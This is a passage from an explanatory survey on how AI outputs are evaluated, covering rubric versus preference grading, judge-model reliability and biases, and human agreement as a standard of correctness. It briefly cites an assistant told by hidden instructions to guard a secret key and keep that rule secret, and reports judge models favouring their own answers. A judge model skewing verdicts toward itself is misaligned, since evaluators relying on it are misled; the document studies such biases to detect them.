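To find out which form is more accurate, an evaluator needs answers whose order of quality is known before grading. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created such an order for *JudgmentBench*. They took 30 legal tasks from a private collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 answer each one at three levels, instructing it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance.

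Fifty-one lawyers graded the results. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| | Rubric | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the intended better answer came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' verdicts | 0.150 | 0.908 |
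| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Preferences look far better in the second row than in the first because pooling removes much of the random error. If 17 lawyers each pick the better answer 67% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling doesn't help when a rubric gives good and bad answers the same points. When the researchers compared a better and a worse answer on one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

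Length complicates the result. Claude wrote more when told to write better, so the intended better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. They kept the excellent answer from each original pair and replaced the weaker one with a new version longer than the excellent answer. The lawyers preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

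A simple model separates the two effects. Suppose being longer helps the excellent answer by L points, being shorter hurts it by the same amount, and everything else about it is worth Q points:

- before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. With answers of equal length, the lawyers would prefer the excellent one about 57% of the time. That is not far above the rubric's 54.2%, though the two figures come from different sets of pairs. Some of the length effect may be justified, since a longer memo can contain more useful analysis. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence for the speed of preference judgments than for their accuracy.

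The lawyers with 20 or more years of practice preferred the intended better answer 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, or they may disagree with Claude about what makes a memo excellent.

All eight judge models in the study also did better with preferences than with rubrics. GPT-5.4's rubric scores show one reason. From the intermediate to the excellent answers, the average points it gave for meeting criteria rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but the average points it deducted rose from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent answers scored lowest. The deductions probably grew because longer answers gave the judge more to object to.

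### Blind comparison with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses preferences on a much larger scale. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. For a public set of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and people. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beat or tied with the human professional's.

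The best of the seven models in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI did not report a GDPval result for its later GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

More recent models appear in a separate ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866 on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judge models compares the models' work on 220 tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating is fixed at 1600. Under the usual Elo formula, Claude Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash means it would win about 82% of comparisons between the two. The ranking doesn't measure how often an expert would prefer a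 model's work to a professional's, so its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier percentages.

Counting ties as successes also raises the percentages. A model that wins 10% of comparisons, ties 50% and loses 40% scores 60%, but the human it is compared with would score 90% by the same rule. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also gives plain win rates. Neither figure shows whether the work was good enough to use, because a poor report can still beat a worse one.

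Each expert comparison took over an hour on average, and the researchers collected nine per task for each model, or 1,980 in total. They therefore trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The researchers don't consider the grader a full substitute for human experts, and still recommend using them.

### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

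Experts can't say which answer to a philosophical question is correct, but they may agree on whether a particular argument is good. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) introduces LMCA, a benchmark based on this idea. Each item pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it. Experts rate the critique on a rubric that covers, among other things, how central its target is, how strongly it attacks that target and whether its claims are correct. Models then rate the same critiques.

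One text contains an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. It fails because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique is that the moral claim is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. This critique received 0.95, 1 and 1.

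The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 texts, with 2,140 expert ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). A model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average (Epoch AI). The researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because experts disagree somewhat.

The index combines LMCA (60% of the weight) with a set of consistency checks and a test of decision theory (20% each). In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

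Emery Cooper rated almost all of the critiques, and many have no other rating. A model with a high score therefore agrees mainly with one careful researcher. Models may also be able to guess the ratings from the critiques' style. In an earlier version of the dataset, model-written critiques were disproportionately weak and the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong, so a judge could do fairly well by recognizing who wrote each one.

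### How well judge models apply a criterion

Most rubric evaluations now use judge models because experts cost too much. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026), people with doctorates in physics or chemistry, or business degrees, made over 7,000 judgments of whether a response met a particular criterion. The researchers used these judgments to build judge models that cut the cost of evaluation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The best models tested on the benchmark, such as GPT-5, scored only 65.9%.

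Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested judge models in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases. In each case, a judge model reads either a long research report or the record of a coding agent's work and decides whether it meets one criterion. People had already labelled every case.

The score is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the work meets and on criteria that it doesn't. A judge that always answered "met" would get 50%, even if the work met 90% of the criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on research reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding, with 89.4%. The human annotators averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding against the final labels, so the best judges were about as reliable as people.

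The judges mostly made two types of mistakes. They accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or they added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one example of the first type, a user asked a coding assistant for a secret key. The assistant's hidden instructions told it to protect such keys and not to mention the rule. It refused to give the key but quoted the rule. The criterion was whether the assistant had avoided revealing its instructions, and a judge model answered yes because the key was safe.

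A judge's small error rate matters more when a response must meet many criteria to pass. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra leads a document-reading benchmark, GDP.pdf, with 33.2%. A model gets credit for a task only if its response meets every criterion, and the benchmark has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, about 13 each. If a judge graded each criterion correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes were independent, a response that met all 13 criteria would pass only 51% of the time.

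Peng and colleagues found that asking a judge about one criterion at a time reduced errors. When they put four or five criteria about a coding record into one request, every judge they tested did worse, often by 10 points or more. Asking several times and taking the majority verdict also reduced errors, with most of the gain coming within three to five votes.

### Models are worse at writing criteria

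In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters who writes the rubric. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers, each with one that people had preferred, and had judge models choose between the two with no rubric, with a model-written rubric and with a human-written one. The human writers saw only the request, so they couldn't fit their criteria to the answers. The table shows how often three of the judges chose the answer that people preferred.

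| Judge model | No rubric | Model-written rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across all seven judges, human-written rubrics were 22 to 28 points better than model-written ones. Having a model write more rubrics for each pair didn't help. The five methods of writing rubrics with a model recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they produced matched nothing in the human rubric. Some of those may have been reasonable, but given the accuracy figures, many probably were not.

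One request, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", doesn't give an interest rate. At 3% a year, 120,000 grows to about 291,000, and at 6% to about 689,000. The human rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge rejected that answer and preferred one that assumed 3%.

Rubrics look valuable in RubricBench and almost useless in JudgmentBench, and the choice of answers explains much of the difference. For RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. In JudgmentBench, the longer answer was nearly always the one intended to be better. Grading by overall impression works well when the more impressive answer really is better, and a rubric is most useful when it isn't. Because RubricBench favors difficult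 pairs, judges without a rubric would probably do better on ordinary pairs than they do in the table.

### Faults in rubrics

Before building RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues audited 300 criteria from existing benchmarks. They later removed about 6% of criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. The first four faults below are based on their reasons for removal, and the last two come from Zhang and colleagues' comparison of human-written and model-written rubrics. Most of the examples extend the legal case above.

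| Fault | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion depends on taste | "The memo is elegant" | Graders apply different standards |
| It needs information that the grader doesn't have | "Uses the most up-to-date information", with no date given | The right verdict changes over time |
| It combines several conditions | "Finds the clause and states the notice period" | An answer that does one of the two has no clear mark |
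| The evidence can't settle it | "Considered other solutions", when the grader sees only the final memo | The grader has to guess |
| It is strict about something unnecessary | Requires a particular software library that the user never requested | Good answers lose marks |
| The rubric omits an essential requirement | No criterion covers whether the task is possible | Confident nonsense can win |

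A judge can misapply a good rubric and reach a bad verdict. RubricBench includes cases in which a judge identified that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway for its clear explanation. Other judges counted how many criteria each answer met, as if all mattered equally. When both answers met every criterion, one judge made up another to choose between them. An evaluator can prevent some of these errors by marking which criteria are essential and stating what to do in a tie.

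### Position, length and self-preference

A judge has position bias if its verdict depends on which answer it reads first. To detect this, the evaluator runs every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Suppose the judge picks the same winner both times in 80 of 100 pairs, and picks whichever answer comes first in the other 20. In each of those 20 pairs, one of the two verdicts is wrong unless the answers are equally good.

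Many evaluations put each model first half of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses GDPval tasks to compare the value of AI work with the energy it uses, does this. It stops position bias from favouring either model, but it also pulls scores towards 50%. If a model deserves to win 80% of comparisons and the judge chooses by position alone in 20% of them, the model's measured win rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. The judge prompt in *WorkFactory* (2026) includes an instruction not to favour a submission because of its position. This may help, but the evaluator still needs the swap test to check.

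Length bias is harder to measure because longer answers are sometimes better. JudgmentBench's method of reversing which answer is longer works for both people and judge models. A simpler test is to pad an answer with repetition, which adds no value, and see whether its score rises. An evaluator can also check how well word count alone predicts the judge's verdicts.

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers. To detect it, an evaluator has to compare the judge's verdicts with those of experts or other judges, since the judge's own answers may be better and deserve to win. Suppose experts prefer model A's answers to model B's in 50% of comparisons, and a judge built on a third model prefers them in 51%. If model A as judge prefers them in 62%, the extra 11 or 12 points are probably self-preference. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models that make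 mistakes similar to their own, so switching to a different judge may not remove the problem entirely.

Experts may recognize a model even when its name is hidden. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the names from the files but acknowledge that this might still have happened with some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

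### Judges that cannot solve the question

A judge model without a reference answer has to work out what a correct answer would be. If it can't, it may reject correct answers and accept wrong ones that match its own mistake.

Suppose a judge and a model each answer 100 questions with definite answers, and the judge accepts the model's answer only when the two answers match. The model is right on 80 questions and the judge on 70, and they are both right on 65. They are both wrong on 15, and on 10 of those they give the same wrong answer. The judge therefore accepts 65 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, giving the model a score of 75%. This is close to the model's real accuracy of 80%, even though the judge marked 25 answers incorrectly by accepting 10 wrong ones and rejecting 15 correct ones.

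Claude Opus 4 made this kind of mistake on the argument about Aunt Dahlia. It rated the strength of the failed critique at 0.9 out of 1, while the experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.1. Its explanation repeated the critique's error of claiming that the first premise contained an "ought" because it described a belief about what someone ought to do. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Giving the model examples with ratings beforehand prevented some of these failures.

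When a correct reference answer exists, giving it to the judge makes grading much easier. For open-ended work, however, a single reference can cause the same problem as a narrow rubric. If the expert's reference memo recommends asking for consent, the judge may mark down an answer that shows how to proceed without needing it.

### When a judge agrees with experts as often as experts do

People usually defend judge models by arguing that they agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. The GDPval grader comes close, agreeing with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between experts. In *Joules-to-GDP*, the judge model agreed with experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

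This defence has some force. If two qualified people disagree about a memo, it would be unreasonable to demand that a judge model agree with both. But an agreement rate counts how many verdicts differ and ignores which way they differ. Suppose experts compare model A's work with model B's on 100 tasks and prefer each model on 50. A judge agrees with the experts on 66 tasks:

- If the other 34 verdicts split evenly, the judge also prefers A on 50 tasks.
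- If all 34 go to A, the judge prefers A on 84 tasks.
- If all 34 go to B, the judge prefers A on only 16 tasks.

The agreement rate is 66% in every case. Experts' disagreements may come largely from individual tastes that average out across many graders, but a judge model's bias towards long answers won't average out, because the same model grades everything.

Using several judge models helps only if their errors differ. In RuVerBench, the average overlap between the errors of three leading judges was 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges with similar accuracy would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. The judges would then have made the same mistakes about three or four times as often as chance would predict, although Peng and colleagues call the overlap surprisingly low.

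An evaluator should therefore check whether the judge's disagreements with experts favour one model, longer answers or a particular kind of task, and whether the experts' own verdicts lean the same way. Experts can share a bias too, as the lawyers' response to longer memos suggests, and a judge with the same bias will agree with them more often. Where experts are reliable, evaluators can also use a random sample of their verdicts to estimate and correct the judge's error for each model.

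## Agreement among people as the standard of correctness

Experts often disagree about which of two answers is better, so an evaluator who relies on people has to decide what their agreement means. People can agree on a wrong answer to a factual question, so their agreement is only evidence there, but it may be the only standard for a question of taste, such as who was the best player at the 2026 World Cup.

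The argument for treating agreement as evidence of correctness goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, as McCoy and Prelec explain in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017). If each voter has a better than even chance of picking the better of two options, the majority is more likely to pick it than a single voter is, and its chance approaches 100% as the group grows. With 101 independent voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. An evaluator can't tell from the votes alone which kind of group they have asked.

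Aroyo and Welty (2015) claim in *Truth Is a Lie* that outside mathematics, truth is relative and has most to do with consensus. This goes too far, since facts such as a person's date of birth don't depend on agreement. But their own examples are about interpreting sentences, where the claim is much more plausible because a sentence means roughly what people take it to mean.

### Majority, distribution and group

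Take the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets, and suppose that 60% of residents say yes and 40% say no. Majority marking counts "yes" as correct and "no" as wrong. The alternative is to compare the model's answers with the label distribution. One common measure is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |model's share − people's share|

The sum is over the possible answers. The distance is 0 if the model gives each answer as often as people do, and 1 if it gives only answers that nobody chose.

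Model A always answers yes, and model B answers yes 60% of the time. A's distance is ½ × (|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) = 0.4.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score under majority marking | 100% | 60% |
| Distance from the label distribution (lower is better) | 0.4 | 0 |

Which model is better depends on its use. B represents the population well, which is useful for simulating a survey. But it is an odd source of advice, because a resident who asks the same question twice could get opposite answers. B's answers also match a randomly chosen resident's view 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% for A's. Neither rule gives credit to a model that reports the split, unless the grader reads the percentages from the text.

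Estimating the distribution of people's answers also takes many more labels than finding the majority answer. If the true split is 60–40 and the evaluator asks only ten people, the observed split will differ from the true one by about 12 points on average, so even a model that predicts the true split exactly will get an average distance of about 0.12. With 100 people, that distance falls to about 0.04.

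An evaluator can also specify the group whose answers count as correct. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses 2,088 multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys, with a separate distribution of answers for each country, for a total of 28,763 country-question pairs. For each pair, the model has to match that country's distribution.

Overall figures can hide large errors about groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people prefer an option, and in the other 20% do. A model gets the groups backwards, giving 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Its overall share of 50% is right, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

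### Approval from people who usually disagree

The fourth definition counts an answer as good if it wins approval from people who normally disagree with each other. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users write notes that correct or explain posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula behind it, which predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

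predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how lenient this rater is compared with others.
- i_n is how helpful the note is once the other terms have explained as much of its ratings as they can. Only this number decides whether X shows the note.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

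The program infers who is on which side from the ratings alone, by finding the positions that best predict all the ratings.

Imagine that μ is 0.2, that every rater is equally lenient (i_u = 0), and that the raters form two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Note X has 90 ratings of 1 (helpful) from the first camp and 10 ratings of 0 from the second. Note Y averages 0.8 in both camps. For note X, the formula has to satisfy two equations:

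- first camp: 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1
- second camp: 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0

For note X, the solution is f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0.3. For note Y, it is f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.6. Note X has the higher average rating, 0.9 against 0.8, but note Y has the higher score because the formula attributes X's popularity to its viewpoint.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) runs a version in which a note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings. Note Y would therefore count as helpful, and note X would not. The program also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for i_n as for f_n, so it explains ratings by viewpoint where possible.

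As a side effect, the penalty lowers the scores of new notes. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that it works like nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note's real ratings alone would give it a score of 0.6, it needs 18 of them to reach 0.40, because 0.6 × 18 ÷ 27 = 0.40. Of 529,847 notes that had passed every other test, about a third would also pass this one if they received more ratings of the same quality. A low score can therefore mean that few people have rated the note, rather than that people disagree about it.

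In survey experiments by Wojcik and colleagues, people with different political affiliations found the notes selected by the formula more helpful than those chosen by a rule that ignored viewpoints. Reading the notes also improved people's understanding of the posts' claims. This second result is important because it measures something other than approval, and people in both camps could approve of a note that is wrong.

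An evaluator could use the same formula on ratings of model answers if each person rates many answers, since the program infers viewpoints only from patterns across them. The result would cover just one kind of disagreement because X's official version places everyone on a single scale, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains. Two people who vote alike but disagree about religion could end up on the same side of that scale, and the formula then couldn't detect whether an answer bridged their disagreement.

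### Whether disagreement is real or careless

Keeping the label distribution makes sense only if the minority's answers are informative. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and argue that machine learning usually treats disagreement as noise.

Aroyo and Welty had already argued that labels from many people show the range of reasonable interpretations of a sentence. In 2019 Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski studied judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreements often persisted when they collected more ratings or gave the raters more context.

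For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 examples of similar tasks. People disagreed strongly on a noticeable number of the examples in this dataset, ChaosNLI. With this many labels, it is easy to rule out carelessness as the main cause. If everyone knew the right answer and one person in five picked the wrong one by accident, the chance of 40 or more wrong answers out of 100 would be less than 1 in 100,000. But a persistent split can still contain errors, because many people may share a misconception.

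The best models of 2020 were nearly perfect on the ChaosNLI examples where people agreed and barely better than guessing where they didn't. Part of that gap comes from counting the most popular label as the correct one. If 100 people split 40–35–25 over three labels, the top label is only slightly more popular than the next, and another 100 people might well have favored a different one.

Newer models also disagree with each other most on the texts that divide people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three of them and 13 language models applied the same written rules to the texts, for example to decide whether a text used moral rhetoric. The models' disagreement on a text is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0 when they all agree and 0.5 when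 they split evenly. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts where all three humans gave the same answer and 0.250 on texts where they split. Two dissenters among 13 models would produce a disagreement of roughly 0.250.

This gives evaluators an easy way to find contested texts, though it will miss any that all the models misread in the same way. The three human coders also wrote the study and had no joint training on the rules, so trained coders might have agreed more.

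Some of the disagreement came from vague instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Evaluators should therefore try clearer instructions before concluding that a question divides people. They should also avoid rules that create agreement artificially, such as requiring a "no" in every unclear case, which leaves the texts as ambiguous as before. For cases that stay ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range. If 50 of 100 texts clearly belong to a category and another 20 are ambiguous, the share is between 50% and 70%.

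### Why pooled labels flatter judge models

Many studies of judge models combine several people's ratings into one pooled label, such as the median, and measure how often the judge matches it. They then compare that rate with how often people match each other. The comparison is unfair because a pooled label is more stable than one person's rating.

Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of choosing the more popular of two labels. Two raters agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, but a rater agrees with the majority of seven others 65% of the time. A judge model that behaved exactly like one more human would also agree with that majority 65% of the time, which would seem better than the 58% agreement between two humans.

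*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in published results. In one dataset, six people rated how well 400 messages explained changes to a program. On the 200 messages where their ratings differed most, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.40. Comparing each rater with the pooled label of the other five instead raised the human figure to 0.57, and the remaining gap of 0.06 was not statistically significant.

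Selecting items on which certain raters disagree causes a further distortion, because those raters are bound to agree poorly on them and almost anyone else looks better. On the most contested summaries in another dataset, GPT-4-turbo still appeared to beat people after the correction. To test this, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place. Under the same conditions, the human's apparent lead was 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo.

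Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the matched human figure. Three newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did not consistently do better.

He and colleagues also propose a score that compares a judge with individual raters and gives more weight to items on which people agree. In their example, an item rated 5, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale gets a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4 and 3 gets 0.67, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 gets zero. This is a sensible way to rank judges, but it leaves out the most contested items, so an evaluator who cares about those has to report them separately.

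### Bland answers and the range of reasonable views

A rule that rewards approval from opposing camps may favour answers that offend nobody. "There are good arguments on both sides" might win more approval than an answer that explains the arguments. Waiting for agreement also takes time. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, analyzed a year of Community Notes data and found that the system was often slow to respond to misinformation and less effective on polarizing topics.

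For long answers, an evaluator can instead measure how many of the reasonable views an answer represents:

coverage of views = views represented ÷ reasonable views that people hold

Wu and Bodhwani call this goal Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. In their version of the car-free streets question, the three views are expanding the streets broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping things as they are. An answer that explains two of them has 67% coverage. It doesn't have to give each view space in proportion to its popularity; measuring that would be a separate test.

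*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind with 60 questions. People have written their own opinions on each one, and the benchmark groups similar opinions together. A judge model reads an answer and predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well each person would feel it represents their view. Under the original instructions, the judge rates how well the *entire* answer represents one person's view. The paper points out that an answer that fairly describes three views could then score badly with all three groups, because two-thirds of it describes what other people think. The researchers therefore changed the instructions, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

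Neutral answers don't necessarily cover more views. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), scores on OvertonBench, a coverage test based on human judgments, had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. This is some evidence that coverage tests don't simply reward bland answers.

Other tests take views from material that people wrote for their own purposes. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which extracts opinions from online discussions and checks which of them a model's answers express. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) does something similar with book reviews, measuring how many perspectives appear in the model's reviews and how far their proportions differ from those in human reviews. Comparing the model's reviews with an equal number of human reviews is a good precaution, since 50 people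 would not cover every view either.

*POW* (2025) tested which political positions models would defend on request. Most models could not or would not argue for authoritarian positions, or for views that combined right-wing economics with social liberalism. These models might still describe those positions fairly when asked about a dispute.

All of these tests need a list of reasonable views, and popularity alone can't determine what belongs on it. If the list included every opinion in a survey, an answer about vaccines would lose points for leaving out the claim that they contain microchips. Evidence about separate groups is also scarce. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works and found four that met their criteria for testing the range of views in a whole population, but none that did so separately for countries or for groups within them.

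### False majorities and unrepresentative ones

TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, is the classic demonstration that popular answers can be false. Some people get its 817 questions wrong because of common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. Larger models of the time tended to do worse, apparently because they were better at reproducing misconceptions in their training text. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest, but majority marking and the label distribution still can't correct a widespread mistake, as with the poll on matrix multiplication.

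Asking experts helps when they know more than the public, but a majority vote of experts can be less accurate than the average expert. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals to guess the prices of 90 works. For a work priced at $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low guess, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once per person.

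Results also depend on who answers. In Wu and Bodhwani's two groups, 80% of people in the first and 20% in the second prefer the same option. If a sample had three times as many people from the first group as from the second, overall support would be 65%. The reverse mix would put it at 35%, changing the majority answer without anyone changing their mind. The type of rater also matters. Nakamura and colleagues found that 165 crowd workers agreed with the doctoral students much less than recent models did.

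Reporting results by group shows these differences, but small groups give unreliable figures. With 100 people in a group, the margin of error on a 50–50 split is about 10 points, and with 20 people it is about 22. An evaluator who divides a sample by age, gender and religion at once may have only a few people in each group.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec and colleagues propose a way to recover the truth when the majority is wrong. The evaluator asks each person for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The evaluator then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

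One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but McCoy said that only a third of a group of MIT students got this right, RetailWire reports. Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with a simple model of the question. Common knowledge makes it 7 to 5 that Philadelphia is the capital. If it were, 20 out of 21 people (95.2%) would say yes. Because it isn't, only two-thirds (66.7%) do. People know these figures but not which situation is real, so they treat their own answer as a clue:

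1. A yes voter concludes that Philadelphia has a 2/3 chance of being the capital, and predicts that 2/3 × 95.2% + 1/3 × 66.7% = 85.7% of people will say yes.
2. A no voter concludes that the chance is only 1/6, and predicts that 1/6 × 95.2% + 5/6 × 66.7% = 71.4% will say yes.
3. Since two-thirds of people are yes voters, the average prediction is 2/3 × 85.7% + 1/3 × 71.4% = 81.0%.
4. The actual share is 66.7%, which is lower than predicted. "No" gets 33.3% of the votes instead of the predicted 19.0%, so the rule picks "no".

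The rule works here because every prediction is a weighted average of the votes expected in the two situations. The true answer gets more votes in the real situation than it would in the other, so it also gets more than people predict.

Asking people how confident they are would not have been enough. Prelec and colleagues give a second model, for the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Two-thirds again vote yes, and voters on each side are exactly as confident as before. Only their predictions of the vote differ from the first case. Yes voters predict that 50% will say yes and no voters predict 25%, an average of about 42%. The actual share is higher, at 66.7%, so the rule picks "yes".

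In experiments with 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that votes would split fairly evenly. For the art prices, the rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to choose a high price from 50% to about 25%.

The rule can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has. It also requires people to have some idea of what others think. The economist Aurélien Baillon notes in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* that if everyone predicts an even split, the rule just returns the majority answer. People can also manipulate the rule by predicting a low share for the answer they want to win. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people by a method related to peer prediction, which rewards accurate predictions and surprisingly popular answers.

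Rankings are harder because five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and few people could predict how often others would choose each one. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) looks for ways to overcome this problem.

Prelec and colleagues also recommend the rule for judgments of artistic merit, which is harder to defend if merit is a matter of taste. If 60% of people prefer one of two poems and everyone expected 80% to, the rule selects the other poem, though being more popular than expected doesn't make it better.

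### Where agreement is a defensible standard

Agreement can define correctness when people's usage or opinions are what the question is about.

| Question | Role of agreement | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Evidence, which may mislead | Match with a reliable record; without one, the view of experts or the surprisingly popular answer |
| Would this email sound rude to a colleague? | The standard, because people's reactions settle it | The label distribution among people like the colleague |
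| What do Brazilians think of a carbon tax? | The standard, because their opinions are the fact in question | Distance from a representative survey of Brazilians |
| Which of two poems do readers prefer? | The standard for those readers only | The share who prefer each poem, by group |
| Should the city expand its car-free streets? | Evidence of what residents want, but not proof of what is right | Coverage of reasonable views, and whether each side finds the description of its view fair |

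For the second row, the choice of method depends on how much people agree. If 95 of 100 people find an email polite, majority marking is good enough and takes much less work than matching a distribution. If they split 55–45, the majority label depends too much on which 100 people the evaluator happened to ask.

Agreement is hardest to use as a standard for moral and political questions. Majorities in many societies once accepted slavery, so anyone who thinks moral questions have true answers will treat majority agreement as weak evidence. Someone who thinks they have no true answers still has to decide whose agreement counts, and survey results can't settle that. But people on each side of a dispute can reasonably judge whether an answer states their own position accurately, and an evaluator can score answers on that accuracy without deciding who is right.

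## Combining a small checked sample with cheaper measures

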